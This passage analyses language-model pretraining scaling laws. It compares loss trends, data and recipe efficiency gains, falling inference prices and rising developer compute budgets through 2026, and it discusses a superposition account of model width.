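The loss is an average over all tokens, and the tokens that depend on a particular ability may be rare. If a model became much better at arithmetic and its loss fell by 1 nat on the 1% of tokens that require it, the average would fall by only 0.01 nats. The model in the worked example could get the same average reduction from about 25% more compute, with the improvement spread over every kind of text.

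Liu thinks a low loss is necessary for good performance but may not be sufficient. Of two models with the same loss, the wider one could be better at tasks that need knowledge and the deeper one better at reasoning.

Small improvements in loss can still matter over long texts. The gap between a model's predictions and ideal ones adds up with each token, so halving the loss above L0 doubles how long a text can get before the total reaches a given limit. Liu suggests that once a model can write coherently for long enough to reason and correct itself, developers should stop pre-training and teach the remaining abilities in other ways. There may be a critical loss at which this becomes possible, but Liu does not give a value for it.

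Those other ways lie outside the scaling formula. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, changes what a model does with the knowledge it has. Inference-time computation lets the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Either can raise a benchmark score while the pre-training loss stays the same. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, OpenAI credits the model to large bets on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, so we cannot attribute its score of 98% on the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark to scale alone.

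Changing the training text also affects a model's ability in ways that loss does not measure. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. They compared benchmark scores because losses can't be compared between models trained on different text. At their largest compute budget, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

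### Pre-training results in late 2026

OpenAI has published the losses of 13 of its models before post-training, measured on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results, one falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and the other by 0.156 a year after February 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same data as confirmation that pre-training continues to improve.

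The data rule out a plateau on this test, but they do not confirm the scaling law. If compute grows by a steady factor each year and nothing else changes, the law predicts that yearly improvements will shrink, but OpenAI's grew sevenfold. With compute growing fourfold a year, the one-sixth law predicts that the reducible loss will fall by about 21% annually. At that rate, the loss could fall by 0.156 nats in one year only if it started about 0.76 nats above L0, which is nearly three times the reducible loss in the worked example. Compute may have grown more than fourfold a year, or better data and methods may have lowered the coefficients. Plotting losses against release dates cannot separate these causes.

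Magic, a smaller company, has published losses against compute. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports losses in bits per byte for four runs, spaced roughly a factor of ten apart in compute.

| Held-out text | 10²¹ operations | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.246 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.194 |
| Research papers | 0.527 | 0.463 | 0.407 | 0.383 |
| Reasoning on maths problems | 0.890 | 0.770 | 0.647 | 0.587 |

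Under the one-sixth law, the third tenfold increase should bring 46% as much improvement as the first. It brought 33% as much on code, 38% on papers and 50% on maths. Results kept improving with larger runs, and the gains shrank roughly as the law predicts, but four data points are too few to establish the exponent.

Magic also matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute. If both recipes follow the one-sixth law with the same L0, a 48% lower coefficient would explain the whole saving, so a gain this large does not require a better exponent.

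### Falling prices and rising budgets

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies greatly between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on a second.

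Meanwhile, the largest developers are spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Budgets can rise while prices fall, because a developer can reach an old level of ability more cheaply and still pay more to reach a new one. The totals do not show how much went to larger pre-training runs.

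Superposition can explain little of the fall in prices. If the price of running a model is proportional to its number of parameters, smaller models alone could explain a 13-fold fall in price each year only if they shrank 13-fold each year. They could do that and keep the same size-dependent loss only if the size coefficient fell by 57% a year. Liu and Gore's fits give a size coefficient of 327 for Chinchilla, from 2022, and 331 for Farseer, from 2025. The two families used different text and tokenizers, but there is no sign of a fall on that scale. Cheaper hardware, longer training of small models, post-training and distillation are more likely causes.

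For a developer with a fixed recipe, the superposition account is more useful. After measuring the width coefficient, the developer can use it to calculate how much a wider model would reduce the loss and the largest reduction that any increase in width could achieve, which is 0.093 nats in the worked example. The developer can then compare these reductions with the gains from more layers or more training at the same cost. Forecasting prices or benchmark scores also requires knowing how fast data, post-training and hardware improve, and the account has no terms for these. The account could help explain OpenAI's recent acceleration if the company published each model's width, depth, number of training tokens and loss.
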